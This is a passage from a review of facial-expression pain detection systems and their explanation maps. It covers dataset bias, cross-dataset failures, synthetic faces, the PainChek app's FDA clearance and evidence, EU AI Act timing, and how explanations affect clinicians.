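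The 43% agreement between the resampled models is hard to interpret without comparing it to chance and to the agreement between models trained on the same patients. If all five regions were equally likely to rank first, two models would agree 20% of the time by chance. Models trained on the same patients can also disagree, because networks start training from random numbers. Researchers should therefore retrain several times on the original 25 patients too. If those models agreed 90% of the time, most of the disagreement between the resampled models would come from the change of patients, but if they agreed only 45% of the time, the main problem would be the training procedure.

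For finer detail, researchers can compare the tenth of the face that each map marks most strongly. The area marked in both maps, divided by the area marked in at least one, would be about 0.05 for two random maps. An ordinary correlation across all pixels is less informative because any two maps that leave the background blank will agree there. Averaging the maps would be worse, because in the example above the average would show the eyes and mouth together, even though most of the models might rely on just one of them.

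Comparing the models from an ordinary five-fold test takes less work, because they already exist, but it makes explanations look too stable, because any two of those models share 15 of their 20 training patients. Even so, performance varies a good deal between folds. In *Pain in 3D*, one model's F1 for frames with a PSPI of 3 or more averaged 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across folds. *Evaluating the Effectiveness Generalizability and Explainability of Video Swin Transformers* (2024) reports a steadier 0.59 ± 0.04 for its best model and finds that that model's attention maps focus on pain-related regions. To learn whether that focus is stable, researchers would need to compare attention maps for the same new face from models trained on different patients.

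No published study seems to have resampled patients and compared the explanations of a pain model. Computing time is not a convincing reason, because Sabater-Gárriz, Gaya-Morey and colleagues (2024), in *Automated facial recognition system using deep learning for pain assessment*, trained ten networks a total of 150 times on one computer with a single graphics card.

Resampling may make explanations look somewhat less stable than they are, because each resample has fewer different people than the full dataset. It also can't produce a cue that none of the 25 patients showed, so researchers need data from other people to find such cues.

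### Equally accurate models with different maps

The closest evidence on how much explanations vary comes from emotion recognition. In *Assessing the Efficacy of Deep Learning Approaches for Facial Expression Recognition*, Gaya-Morey, Ramis and colleagues (2024) trained 12 networks on each of two collections of faces. The larger collection combines five standard datasets and shows 315 people, most of them posing. The smaller, MuDERI, shows 12 people with intellectual disabilities reacting to things meant to please or upset them.

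Most networks trained on the large collection were more than 80% accurate on new people without disabilities, but their averaged LIME maps differed, especially for sadness and anger. The maps depended on the network's design, as in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, so anyone choosing among these networks by accuracy would also have chosen an explanation, largely without intending to.

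The maps varied more between networks and marked less intuitive regions when the networks were trained on MuDERI, which includes only 12 people. This is consistent with small datasets allowing many different solutions, but the number of people may not be the only cause. MuDERI also has awkward camera angles and far more examples of happiness than of other emotions. Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared the maps by eye, so the size of the difference is unknown.

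They also found that when the networks trained on the large collection classified the people in MuDERI, accuracy fell below 55%, yet the maps stayed much the same. The networks still relied on the usual areas of the face but often misclassified what those areas showed. A familiar-looking map is therefore no assurance that a model works on a new group of people.

### Shoulder pain and heat pain

Testing a model on a different dataset is harder than resampling the same one, because the recordings differ in other ways besides the people in them. In *Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection* (2022), Prajod, Huber and André trained one network on shoulder pain from UNBC-McMaster and another on heat pain from BioVid. They tested each network on both datasets and used heat maps to investigate the differences.

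Both networks started from the same emotion recognition model, trained on about 420,000 faces. For UNBC-McMaster, Prajod and colleagues kept only the first frame whenever the PSPI score stayed the same for more than five frames. They trained on 20 patients, used one to check progress and tested on four. For BioVid, they compared no pain with the highest heat level and took one frame from each clip, four seconds in, when reactions tend to peak. They left out 20 people who had not visibly reacted to the heat, as the dataset's creators recommend, and tested on 15 of the remaining 67.

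| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Average F1 | Pain images recognised | Painless images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder pain | Shoulder pain | 83% | 0.80 | 88% | 71% |
| Shoulder pain | Heat pain | 59% | 0.55 | 90% | 28% |
| Heat pain | Heat pain | 70% | 0.69 | 54% | 87% |
| Heat pain | Shoulder pain | 67% | 0.66 | 61% | 80% |

The shoulder model did much worse on heat pain than on shoulder pain. It still recognised 90% of the pain images, but it classified 72% of the painless ones as pain. The heat model did about equally well on both datasets, although it missed more than a third of the pain images in each.

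Both results on shoulder pain come from the same four patients, chosen because they had agreed to have their pictures published. The results imply that about 70% of the shoulder test images showed pain, compared with fewer than a fifth of all frames in the dataset. The share is higher in the test images because removing repeated frames removes mostly painless ones. A program that labelled every test image as pain would have been about 70% accurate, slightly better than the heat model, though its average F1 would have been only about 0.41.

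Prajod and colleagues compared what the two networks relied on by subtracting one network's LRP map of an image from the other's map of the same image. Relevance was higher around the eyes for the shoulder model, especially when they were closed, and higher around the mouth for the heat model, especially when teeth were visible.

At least two people labelled every test image for closed eyes and for visible teeth. The researchers then took the numbers from a late layer of each model and trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from those numbers alone. A higher F1 score means the model represents that feature more clearly. The average F1 for closed eyes was 81.6% with the shoulder model and 78.4% with the heat model. For visible teeth, it was 73.5% with the shoulder model and 82.5% with the heat model.

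The difference for teeth is fairly large, but the difference for closed eyes is only about three percentage points. Both were highly significant in the statistical test, which compared 500 random splits. But all 500 used the same images of 19 people, so the very small p-values are weak evidence that the differences would hold for other patients. The method also shows what information a network contains, but not whether that information affects its answer. To test that, researchers could change only the eyes or the teeth in an image and see whether the pain output changed.

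Prajod and colleagues trained both networks four more times from different random starts and found significant differences every time, so a lucky start probably didn't produce the result. But every run used the same people, and a different set of 20 shoulder patients might have led to a different emphasis.

The networks may differ because closed eyes are a more reliable sign of pain in the shoulder dataset than in BioVid. The shoulder patients usually looked at the camera and closed their eyes in pain. Some BioVid volunteers kept their eyes shut even when nothing hurt, so about 20% of the painless heat images showed closed eyes. This difference probably explains many of the shoulder model's false alarms.

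The labels add to this effect. Closed eyes alone give a PSPI of 1, so if the researchers counted every score above 0 as pain, a shoulder patient with closed eyes and an otherwise still face was labelled as in pain. An open mouth adds nothing to PSPI, so a patient who only bared her teeth was labelled as not in pain. BioVid's labels depend on temperature, so a network can use the mouth to predict them. About 90% of the images with visible teeth came from BioVid.

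A nurse could therefore get different explanations for the same resident from two models because of how volunteers in two laboratories behaved and how researchers labelled them. If the resident tends to doze in her chair, the shoulder model might classify her as in pain and highlight her closed eyes. That map would be faithful to the model and could well be stable across resamples of the shoulder patients, but it would not be valid for her.

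### Does a change of people or a change of setting do the damage?

Prajod and colleagues describe two earlier studies that help to separate the causes. In 2019, Othman and co-workers trained models on BioVid and on the heat recordings of X-ITE, and each model worked well on the other dataset. The datasets contained different people, but both used heat to cause pain. This suggests that a model can work on new faces, at least when the cause of pain and the kind of label stay the same.

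Also in 2019, Dai and co-workers tested networks that had done extremely well on UNBC-McMaster. The networks classified every image of posed pain as painless, apparently because they had learned features specific to UNBC-McMaster. A model that used action units did better on posed pain but performed poorly on 20 people from BioVid, many of whom had their eyes closed for most of the recording. A model that uses action units can still fail if a unit means something else in the new setting.

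Chen and colleagues had more success with action units. They used a commercial detector to find the units and trained a second step on UNBC-McMaster to recognise pain from their combinations. The system was 87% accurate on that dataset. They then ran it, without retraining, on 393 clips of 27 people with lung cancer. It found pain in 68 of the 82 clips in which at least two of three human coders had marked a pain-related combination, and no pain in 169 of the 190 in which none had. Its overall accuracy on these 272 clips was also 87%.

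This is an unusually good result for patients filmed at home with a different illness. But the coders had identified "pain" by looking for the same sort of combinations that the system uses, so the test mainly shows that the detector and the second step still worked on new faces. It doesn't show that those combinations were signs of pain in people with cancer. The result also leaves out 121 clips in which only one coder had marked a combination. The system classified 83 of these as pain, and there is no way to tell how many it got right.

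Many developers still test on people from the same laboratories that supplied the training data. *OpenAHBU*, for example, reserves part of each of its two pain datasets for the final evaluation. Training on one dataset and testing on the other would be more informative, since one induces pain with heat and the other with electric shocks.

Another approach is to adjust the model to each new patient. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) trains a model on 77 people from BioVid and adapts it to each of ten others without needing the original videos, which is useful when those videos are private. *Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) also adapts models to individuals, using BioVid and UNBC-McMaster.

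There is a good case for adapting a model to each patient. In experiments on MuDERI, Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that most networks stayed below 50% accuracy on people who were not in their training data, and did considerably better after training on other clips of the same person. But adaptation makes explanations harder to check, because each patient gets a slightly different model. A test showing that the original model's maps were faithful or stable would have to be repeated on the adapted one.

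### Faces that the training data lack

A model can do well on several datasets and still fail for groups that none of them contain. There are too few videos of real pain to measure these failures properly. For example, only 21 of the 95 older adults with labelled videos in the Regina dataset are men.

Taati and colleagues therefore built SynPAIN from computer-generated faces. It contains 10,710 images in 5,355 pairs, and each pair shows one invented person, once with a neutral face and once with an expression. About half of the expressions are pain, and the rest include talking, smiling and laughing. The invented people are aged either 20 to 35 or 75 to 93 and are split roughly equally among five ethnic groups. The dataset cost less than $800 to produce.

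Taati and colleagues used it to test PwCT (Pairwise with Contrastive Training), a pain model for older adults trained on UNBC-McMaster and the Regina videos. PwCT compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person, so that permanent wrinkles or a lopsided mouth count for less. They also ran FaceReader 9.1, a later version of the program that Lautenbacher and colleagues tested. The table shows how well PwCT separated pain from other expressions and how often FaceReader could not find a face.

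| Generated faces | PwCT, AUROC | FaceReader finds no face, all images | FaceReader finds no face, pain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.729 | 1.2% | – |
| Old | 0.663 | 6.8% | – |
| Women | 0.749 | 2.0% | – |
| Men | 0.670 | 6.6% | – |
| Black | 0.697 | 11.4% | 29.9% |
| White | 0.690 | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 0.721 | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| South Asian | 0.667 | 6.0% | 17.1% |
| East Asian | 0.708 | 0.8% | 3.3% |

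The model did worse on old faces than on young ones, although it is meant for older adults. Each age group has more than 1,000 images each of pain and of other expressions, so chance would rarely produce a gap this large. Scores differ even more across combinations of age and sex, from 0.795 for young women to 0.647 for old men.

The cause of the gap is less clear. PwCT had been trained on older adults, so a lack of old faces in its training data is not an obvious explanation. Taati and colleagues trained the same type of model from scratch on SynPAIN, where both age groups are well represented, and the gap remained (0.755 for young faces and 0.692 for old ones). Wrinkles may make expressions harder to read. The image generator may also draw pain less clearly on old faces, in which case the gap would have little to do with real patients.

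Some of the other results point to the generator. On old faces, a model trained only on old faces scored 0.643, while one trained only on young faces scored 0.695. On men's faces, a model trained only on men scored 0.574, while one trained only on women scored 0.750. It is hard to explain why real men's faces would prepare a model so poorly to recognise pain in men.

PwCT's results look better on real people. In its developers' tests, the correlation with the pain scores was 0.46 for men and 0.50 for women. This gap is much smaller than the one on SynPAIN, though it comes from far fewer people. In Taati and colleagues' tests on the Regina videos, AUROC was 0.787 for people with severe dementia and 0.763 for older adults with normal cognition. The model had not been trained on these people, but the same research team had filmed them in the same way as the training group.

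Dementia may still cause problems that this test could not reveal. Taati and colleagues cite their 2019 study of algorithmic bias in facial analysis of people with dementia as one reason for wanting better data. They also note that a stroke can partly paralyse the face, which makes expressions lopsided. An explanation that marks one side of a stroke patient's mouth could reflect the stroke, the pain or both.

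FaceReader's failures are easier to interpret, because anyone can see that the image contains a face, whether or not the generated expression is a realistic picture of pain. The program failed on 3.7% of neutral Black faces but on 29.9% of those showing pain. Across all expressions, it failed on 18.8% of images of Black men and 4.8% of those of Black women. The exact rates may differ for real photographs, but such a large gap is a good reason to check them before using the software on a ward.

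When FaceReader finds no face, a two-step system produces no action units, pain score or explanation. Reviewing the explanations it does produce would not reveal these failures, which happen most often for Black patients in pain. Developers should report how many faces the software failed to analyse in each group, and the screen should show "no face found" rather than "no pain".

### Adults with cerebral palsy

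Cerebral palsy affects muscle control, often in the face, and many people who have it cannot describe their pain. Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues filmed 53 adults with the condition, mostly during injections or muscle stretching, and selected 109 images from the recordings. Two physiotherapists scored the images using FACS, and an image counted as painless only if both scored it 0.

The physiotherapists agreed more on the pain labels for muscle stretching, which they do themselves, than for injections, which they don't (0.83 versus 0.52, averaged over three pain scales). Injections made up about 60% of the recordings.

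The researchers trained ten networks on 2,583 images of 285 people without cerebral palsy, drawn from UNBC-McMaster, MIntPAIN and the Delaware photographs of posed pain. They took at most 20 frames per person and class from the videos and replaced every background with white so the networks couldn't use the room as a clue. The highest accuracy was about 70% on new people from these datasets and 62.67% on the adults with cerebral palsy.

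That is not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Even if all 109 images were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 72%. The figure is also the highest of ten results on the same images, so it is probably a little too high.

Most of the networks classified too many painless images as showing pain. Four of them correctly classified at least 80% of the pain images but no more than 20% of the painless ones. Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues suspect that open mouths and visible teeth caused these errors, because many of the adults with cerebral palsy had them even when they were not in pain. The heat model in Prajod and colleagues' experiment relied on the same cue. Bared teeth may have been a valid sign of pain in a network's training data but not in these patients.

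To compare explanations between the two groups, the researchers made a LIME map for each image, adjusted it to a standard face shape and averaged the maps. In some networks, the important region differed between the groups. ResNet50 relied mainly on the centre of the face to recognise pain in the original datasets, but on the lower face in people with cerebral palsy. For three small networks, the maps marked the forehead as a sign of "no pain" only in people with cerebral palsy. The maps hardly differed between the groups for InceptionV3 and ResNet101V2, the two networks with the best-balanced results.

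Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues interpret the unchanged maps as a sign that people with and without cerebral palsy express pain in similar ways. The maps don't support this conclusion, because they don't show how a region moved. The emotion networks tested on MuDERI kept much the same maps even though their accuracy fell sharply.

The researchers caution that some people with cerebral palsy smile or laugh when they are in pain, while others moan, flinch or stick out their tongues for reasons unrelated to pain. A map averaged over dozens of people hides such habits, and the carers who know them may be a better source of explanations than any map. Making a separate map for each person and comparing it to that person's recordings with and without pain would at least show whether the network had learned these habits.

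### Generated faces as training data

Developers can add artificial patients when real ones are scarce. The three main ways to make them have had mixed results so far.

Taati and colleagues added the 2,895 older-adult identities from SynPAIN to about 226,000 real training images and tested PwCT on older adults from the Regina dataset. Average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct across all possible cut-offs, rose from 0.345 to 0.369. Random scores would give about 0.125, the share of frames showing pain. The change in AUROC, from 0.775 to 0.778, was not statistically significant. For people with dementia, average precision rose from 0.396 to 0.419, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.787 to 0.778.

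This improvement is real but small, and it applies only to pain scores. Taati and colleagues did not test whether the additional faces made explanations more stable.

A second method transfers a real patient's expression to an invented face. Taati and colleagues report that in an earlier project of this kind, adding such faces to the full set of real data gave no improvement, although it did help when real examples were extremely scarce. A likely reason is that the new faces repeat the same few expressions. Putting 25 patients' expressions on 1,000 other faces may teach a model to ignore appearance, but it adds no new ways of showing pain. The transfer can also distort small movements.

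*Pain in 3D* uses a third method. Its software builds a three-dimensional head, moves the surface according to chosen action-unit intensities and calculates the PSPI score from them. The resulting 82,500 images of 2,500 invented people have exact labels and include the severe expressions that real datasets lack. The next table shows how pretraining on these images affected three models' results on UNBC-McMaster. F1 is for detecting frames with a PSPI of 3 or more, and the figures after "±" show the spread between folds.

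| Model | F1, real data only | F1, generated faces first | Correlation with PSPI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwCT | 0.45 ± 0.23 | 0.47 ± 0.24 | 0.54, 0.55 |
| Plain vision transformer | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.40 ± 0.17 | 0.28, 0.44 |
| ViTPain | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 0.43 ± 0.17 | 0.36, 0.53 |

The generated faces helped the weaker models most. PwCT, the best of the three on real data, hardly improved, and neither of the others overtook it. The extra images therefore seem to have compensated for newer network designs needing more data. There is little sign that they added information about pain that data from 25 patients could not provide.

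Generated datasets can also underrepresent some groups or repeat nearly the same face. The paper describes its invented people as balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but only 82 of the 2,500 are Black and fewer than a third are women. In SynPAIN, 5.7% of pairs of supposedly different East Asian women had a facial similarity above 0.8, while two pictures of the same invented person typically scored 0.72. A person-disjoint split of such data can put almost the same face in both the training and test sets.

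### Why generated faces cannot validate an explanation

The main problem with synthetic images of pain is circularity, because nobody in them is in pain. The expressions are generated from the prompt and from patterns associated with pain in the generator's training pictures, many of which probably show people acting.

For SynPAIN, some requests simply asked for a person in pain, but others named the movements they wanted, such as a lowered brow or raised cheeks. Taati and colleagues then used FaceReader to calculate PSPI scores for the finished images. The averages were 6.7 for pain, 4.3 for other expressions and 2.9 for neutral faces, and the researchers take this as support for the pain images. It does confirm that the generator followed its instructions. But when a request for a lowered brow produces a face with a lowered brow, a high PSPI score is no evidence about how patients look.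 (The 2.9 for neutral faces is a warning about the measuring tool as well, because it would count as mild pain in Wang and colleagues' grouping.)

Two people also sorted the images by expression and agreed with the intended label 96% and 94% of the time. This shows that the images match what people expect pain to look like. People with dementia or cerebral palsy are difficult to assess because their faces may not match that expectation.

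If developers train a network on such images, its heat maps may well mark the brow. The maps could be faithful, and also very stable, since thousands of generated faces follow the same pattern. But the brow would be important because someone had typed "lowered brow". *Pain in 3D* is even more circular, because the same formula determines the generated expressions, their labels and the labels of the real test frames. The software sets only the six PSPI units, so a network cannot learn from the generated faces that an open mouth is a sign of pain.

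A large synthetic dataset therefore doesn't raise the effective sample size for questions about real pain, because it contains no observations of how patients react. Resampling two thousand synthetic people would measure only how consistent the generator is.

They are much better suited to finding faults. Software that controls the action units can put exactly the same expression on young and old faces, or on dark and light skin, which no group of volunteers could do. If the pain score or the marked region changes, the model is responding to appearance. The software could also add bared teeth or closed eyes to an otherwise relaxed face, to test directly for the behaviour that Prajod and colleagues found.

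## Using explained pain estimates in care

In October 2025 PainChek Adult, an Australian app for phones and tablets, became the first product of its kind that the US regulator cleared for sale. The app combines a camera with a carer's checklist, so only part of its score comes from the face.

### What the camera scores and what the carer scores

A carer points the device at the resident's face for three seconds, and the app checks for nine action units that indicate pain. The carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions: nine about the voice, seven about movement, seven about behaviour, four about activity and six about the body. Each sign adds one point, and the total out of 42 means no pain (0 to 6), mild pain (7 to 11), moderate pain (12 to 15) or severe pain (16 or more) (Hoti, Vahia and colleagues, 2026, *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional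 caregiver burden*).

The camera can therefore contribute at most 9 points. If a resident showed all nine facial signs and nothing else, the app would report mild pain; if they showed only six, it would report no pain. A resident whose face hardly moves can still reach the severe category through the carer's answers.

If the camera detects the woman's lowered brow, tightened eyelids and parted lips as her carer lifts her arm, she scores 3 points. The carer notes that she is crying, restless, distressed and resisting care, which brings the total to 7, or mild pain. If the camera misses her tightened eyelids, the total is 6 and the app reports no pain.

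A list of the seven items would faithfully explain the total, which is their sum. But it would not explain why the software reported a lowered brow, and the carer herself supplied four of the seven items.

In a Canadian review of the app, Brett and Severn cite some evidence of bias in the carers' part of the pain score. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents in Australia had lower total scores than other residents, but the difference disappeared when researchers compared only the camera's part. Brett and Severn suggest that the carers were biased or lacked culturally specific training. The groups may also have differed in behaviour that the camera does not record.

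Hoti and colleagues, two of whom have ties to PainChek, analysed 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 residents from routine use of the app. They found that the odds of a moderate or severe pain score were 12 times higher when a resident was distressed. But "distressed" is one of the 42 items in the score, so some association was inevitable, as the researchers acknowledge. The data include no separate measure of pain, so they cannot show how often the app is right.

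### What the US regulator requires

The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), allows trained staff to use PainChek Adult for non-verbal nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia, but only alongside other clinical information. Its classification order, dated October 15, followed PainChek's application through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no equivalent on the market.

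The FDA also set conditions, called special controls, for PainChek and later products of the same type. Manufacturers must:

- test the device on the intended patients in realistic conditions, and report its accuracy and test-retest reliability against a relevant clinical standard
- document the algorithm, its inputs and its outputs in technical detail
- show that users can interpret the output correctly after reading only the instructions
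- describe in the labelling the people whose data they used for training, the people in the clinical tests, and any groups for whom the device is untested or may work poorly
- state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool, and warn of the risks of misreading its output

None of these conditions requires explaining individual scores. A manufacturer could meet them with an app that displays only "moderate pain", if its tests were good enough. This is reasonable for a regulator to accept, because testing on patients shows how often the scores are right, which an explanation does not show. The labelling rules still help in judging explanations. A nurse who reads on the label that everyone in the training data was under 50 has good reason to doubt a heat map of an 85-year-old's eyes.

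The product type covers only conscious adults, which excludes heavily sedated patients. It also describes software that combines several areas of pain assessment, so a system that uses only the face might need a separate review.

### The evidence behind the approval

The main study took place in five US nursing homes, four in Iowa and one in New York. PainChek's own summary covers 103 residents with moderate to severe dementia. At each weekly visit, one rater used the app and another used the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer scores six areas such as facial expression and vocal sounds from 0 to 3. Neither knew the other's result. They assessed each resident at rest and again after movement, up to ten times in all.

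The table shows how often the app chose the same category as the Abbey rater. For no pain and mild pain, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed the target. For moderate and severe pain, only the agreement rate itself had to.

| Abbey category | Agreement | 95% confidence interval | Target | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% | 88.7–96.8% | 85% | Yes |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | 73% | No |
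| Moderate | 75.0% | 65.4–86.8% | 73% | Yes |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | 73% | Yes |

The app missed its target for mild pain, and under the stricter rule it would also have missed the targets for moderate and severe pain, although the company describes the results as strong agreement at every level of pain. The company does warn that the app's ability to assess severe pain is uncertain because few residents had it.

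The published abstract of *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution, a predictive value of only 38.3% for severe pain. This presumably means that the Abbey rater agreed with fewer than two in five of the app's "severe" results. It is compatible with the 83.3% in the table. For example, if the Abbey rater found severe pain in six cases, the app could rate five of these as severe, along with eight others. It would then have found 83% of the severe cases, but the Abbey rater would have agreed with only 5 of its 13 "severe" results (38%).

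Repeated assessments also differed fairly often. The app gave the same category both times in 66.7% of cases. This rate was 82% for residents first rated as having no pain, 56% for mild pain, 53% for moderate pain and 25% for severe pain. The numerical scores were more consistent than the Abbey scores (intraclass correlation 0.73 vs 0.59). Some of the category changes may be due to small score changes near a cut-off, or to real changes in a resident's pain between assessments.

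The app can agree with the Abbey scale and still be wrong about pain. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found only limited evidence for the scale overall, although different raters usually agreed when using it. The app and the scale also rely on many of the same signs, so they will agree if both count distress about being handled as pain.

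Two of the abstract's five authors work for PainChek, so neither account of the study is independent. Brett and Severn found that people at the company had also funded or carried out all the earlier studies. Each of those had fewer than 40 participants, nearly all of them white. One of them, *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021), collected 302 paired assessments from 22 people. At an ICC of 0.3 between assessments of the same person, these provide about as much information as 63 independent assessments. None of the studies that Brett and Severn reviewed measured whether the app led to better pain treatment.

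### An independent test in hospital

University and hospital researchers in London tested PainChek on 63 patients with dementia who had been admitted to hospital unexpectedly. In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) conclude that the app is valid and reliable in this setting, although some of their results are less reassuring.

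When two researchers used the app on the same patient at rest, they got the same category 78% of the time. But 86% of all ratings at rest were "no pain", so they would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.15 at rest and 0.42 after movement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone falls into one category, so Sampson and colleagues also calculated an alternative measure, which was 0.76. Still, because so few ratings at rest indicated pain, they provide weak evidence that two users would agree about a patient in pain.

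The app also reported pain much less often than the other scales. At rest, it reported some pain in 14% of ratings, while PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients and the Abbey scale in 43%. PainChek's standard cut-offs must therefore have missed most of the patients whom PAINAD classified as in pain, although nobody knows which scale was more accurate.

PainChek and PAINAD scores were moderately correlated at rest (0.53) and strongly correlated after movement (0.79). One researcher filled in both scales for the same patient, which probably made the scores more alike. The US study avoided this problem by using separate raters.

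To answer six of the carer's questions, someone must know how the person has been over the previous week, such as whether their sleep has changed. Hospital staff often don't know this. When Sampson and colleagues left out those six items, agreement on the category at rest rose from 78% to 87%. The information may still be valuable in a nursing home, where a carer who has known a resident for years can recognise a change that a three-second video would not show.

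### Two projects outside nursing homes

In *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a two-step system on patients in Beijing. They made 251 one-minute recordings of 61 people in intensive care after surgery, and a nurse and a doctor scored each one with the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool. The researchers classified 98 recordings as no pain (a score of 0), 75 as mild pain (1 or 2) and 78 as severe pain (3 or more).

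OpenFace measured 17 action units in every frame. Cui and colleagues trained several models to distinguish no pain from mild pain, and no pain from severe pain. All of a patient's recordings stayed in one fold, and each test fold included 12 people. The table gives the accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and of a Transformer, a neural network that can relate any two moments in a recording.

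| Model and action units | No pain or mild pain | No pain or severe pain |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no pain" | 56.6% | 55.7% |
| Random forest, all 17 units | 59.6% | 76.1% |
| Random forest, PSPI units | 60.1% | 76.7% |
| Random forest, six selected units | 61.3% | 78.4% |
| Transformer, PSPI units | 69.4% | 81.3% |
| Transformer, six selected units | 70.6% | 84.7% |

These are good results for severe pain in real patients, but mild pain was much harder to detect. The random forest was barely better than always giving the same answer.

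The six selected units were AU1 and AU2 (raised eyebrows), AU4 (lowered brow), AU7 (tightened eyelids), AU17 (raised chin) and AU25 (parted lips). Cui and colleagues argue that intensive-care patients need this set instead of the PSPI units, but their evidence is weak. They chose the six by averaging importance scores over all five folds, so the patients in each test fold had already influenced the choice. The Transformer's advantage for severe pain amounts to only about six recordings. Their PSPI set used blinking (AU45) instead of eye closure (AU43), which may have put it at a disadvantage.

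Removing AU4 (brow lowering) and retraining lowered the Transformer's accuracy for severe pain from 84.7% to 75.6%, the largest drop for any of the six units. This supports the claim that the model relied on the brow. But the observation tool's scores include brow lowering, so a model trained on them would probably use the brow even if it were a poor sign of what patients felt.

Cui and colleagues excluded patients who could not report their pain, had a breathing tube, were deeply sedated, or had dementia or delirium, although these patients most need such a system. The recordings came from one hospital, with steady lighting and patients who looked at the camera. The researchers plan to use the system to alert nurses and record trends, not to replace manual assessment.

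Work at the University of Virginia is at an earlier stage. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026), a university news article from September, describes researcher Cori Espelien's software, which measures small muscle movements in videos of faces. Espelien hopes to help infants, people with dementia and patients with breathing tubes, and is now trying to make the model more accurate and test it in clinics. The article gives no accuracy figures or number of participants, so it offers no evidence that the software works for any of these groups.

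### European rules

The EU's AI Act has special rules for software that recognises emotions. Recital 18, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists disgust as an emotion but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system that showed a nurse the result "disgust, not pain" might therefore come under the emotion rules, even though distinguishing the two would make it safer.

Pain software can still be high-risk as a medical device. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that this happens when an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. Most medical AI meets this test, but some devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, do not. Sampson and colleagues describe PainChek as a Class 1 device with a European CE mark. If its maker can still certify it without an outside body, the high-risk rules may not apply to the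 app at all.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, accuracy, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Article 13 requires instructions that help users interpret the output and, where applicable, describe the system's ability to explain it, but it does not require the system to give a reason for every score.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, and to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027.

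The rules could change again before then. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, describes a December 2025 proposal that would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if it leads a nurse to trust a wrong score. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect users, but its 280 participants were members of the public and none of the images showed pain. Participants were divided into seven groups of 40. One group saw only photographs of faces, and the other six also saw an explanation of a model's answer. Three of these groups saw heat maps or similar masks made by standard methods, including LIME.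 The other three saw action units as text ("nose wrinkled, lips parted"), as marks on the face, or both.

Each participant viewed 28 faces, four for each of six emotions and four neutral. The model had misclassified half of them. For each face, participants chose the emotion they saw and then guessed the model's classification without seeing it.

People who read the action units as text, with or without marks on the face, guessed the model's answers better than people with no explanation. None of the purely visual explanations significantly improved people's guesses. All three kinds of action-unit explanation also helped people judge whether the model would agree with them, but the standard heat maps did not.

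This result favours written action units over heat maps, but the way the system produced the lists weakens the evidence. A separate network detected the action units, and its inputs included the emotion model's prediction. If the model wrongly predicted surprise, the network could have been more likely to list raised eyebrows. Participants may have guessed the prediction well because the list revealed it, even if the list did not describe how the model reached it.

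*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses simple line drawings of the parts of a face that matter as explanations. People could interpret these drawings faster than heat maps. However, the method draws the lines in a separate step that goes beyond the original model, so a drawing can be easy to understand without being faithful to that model.

The strongest evidence on how explanations affect clinicians comes from a different medical problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly without help. A good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps on the chest X-rays. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points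 without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them.

The small difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, so heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from a bad model. The trial does not show how nurses would react to explanations of pain estimates. Nurses can look at the patient's face, which may make some errors easier to catch. But a nurse who sees a lowered brow in the area the map highlights may become more confident in a wrong score.

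### When half the alarms are false

Suppose a nursing home uses a camera system that checks residents regularly and alerts a nurse when it detects pain. Residents are in pain during 20% of the checks. The system detects 80% of the pain (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 80% of the checks without pain (its specificity). In 1,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Pain | No pain | Total |
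|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| No alarm | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Suppose 20% of checks involve pain, and a system is right in 80% of the checks with pain and 80% of those without. Half of its alarms would be false. With 30 residents each checked once an hour for 12 hours, it would produce about 115 alarms a day, about 58 of them false. If only 5% of checks involved pain, 83% of the alarms would be false.

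Every false alarm would also come with an explanation, and many of these explanations would look convincing. The system raises an alarm when a face resembles the pained faces in its training data, so faces that trigger false alarms will tend to show the same movements as faces that trigger correct ones.

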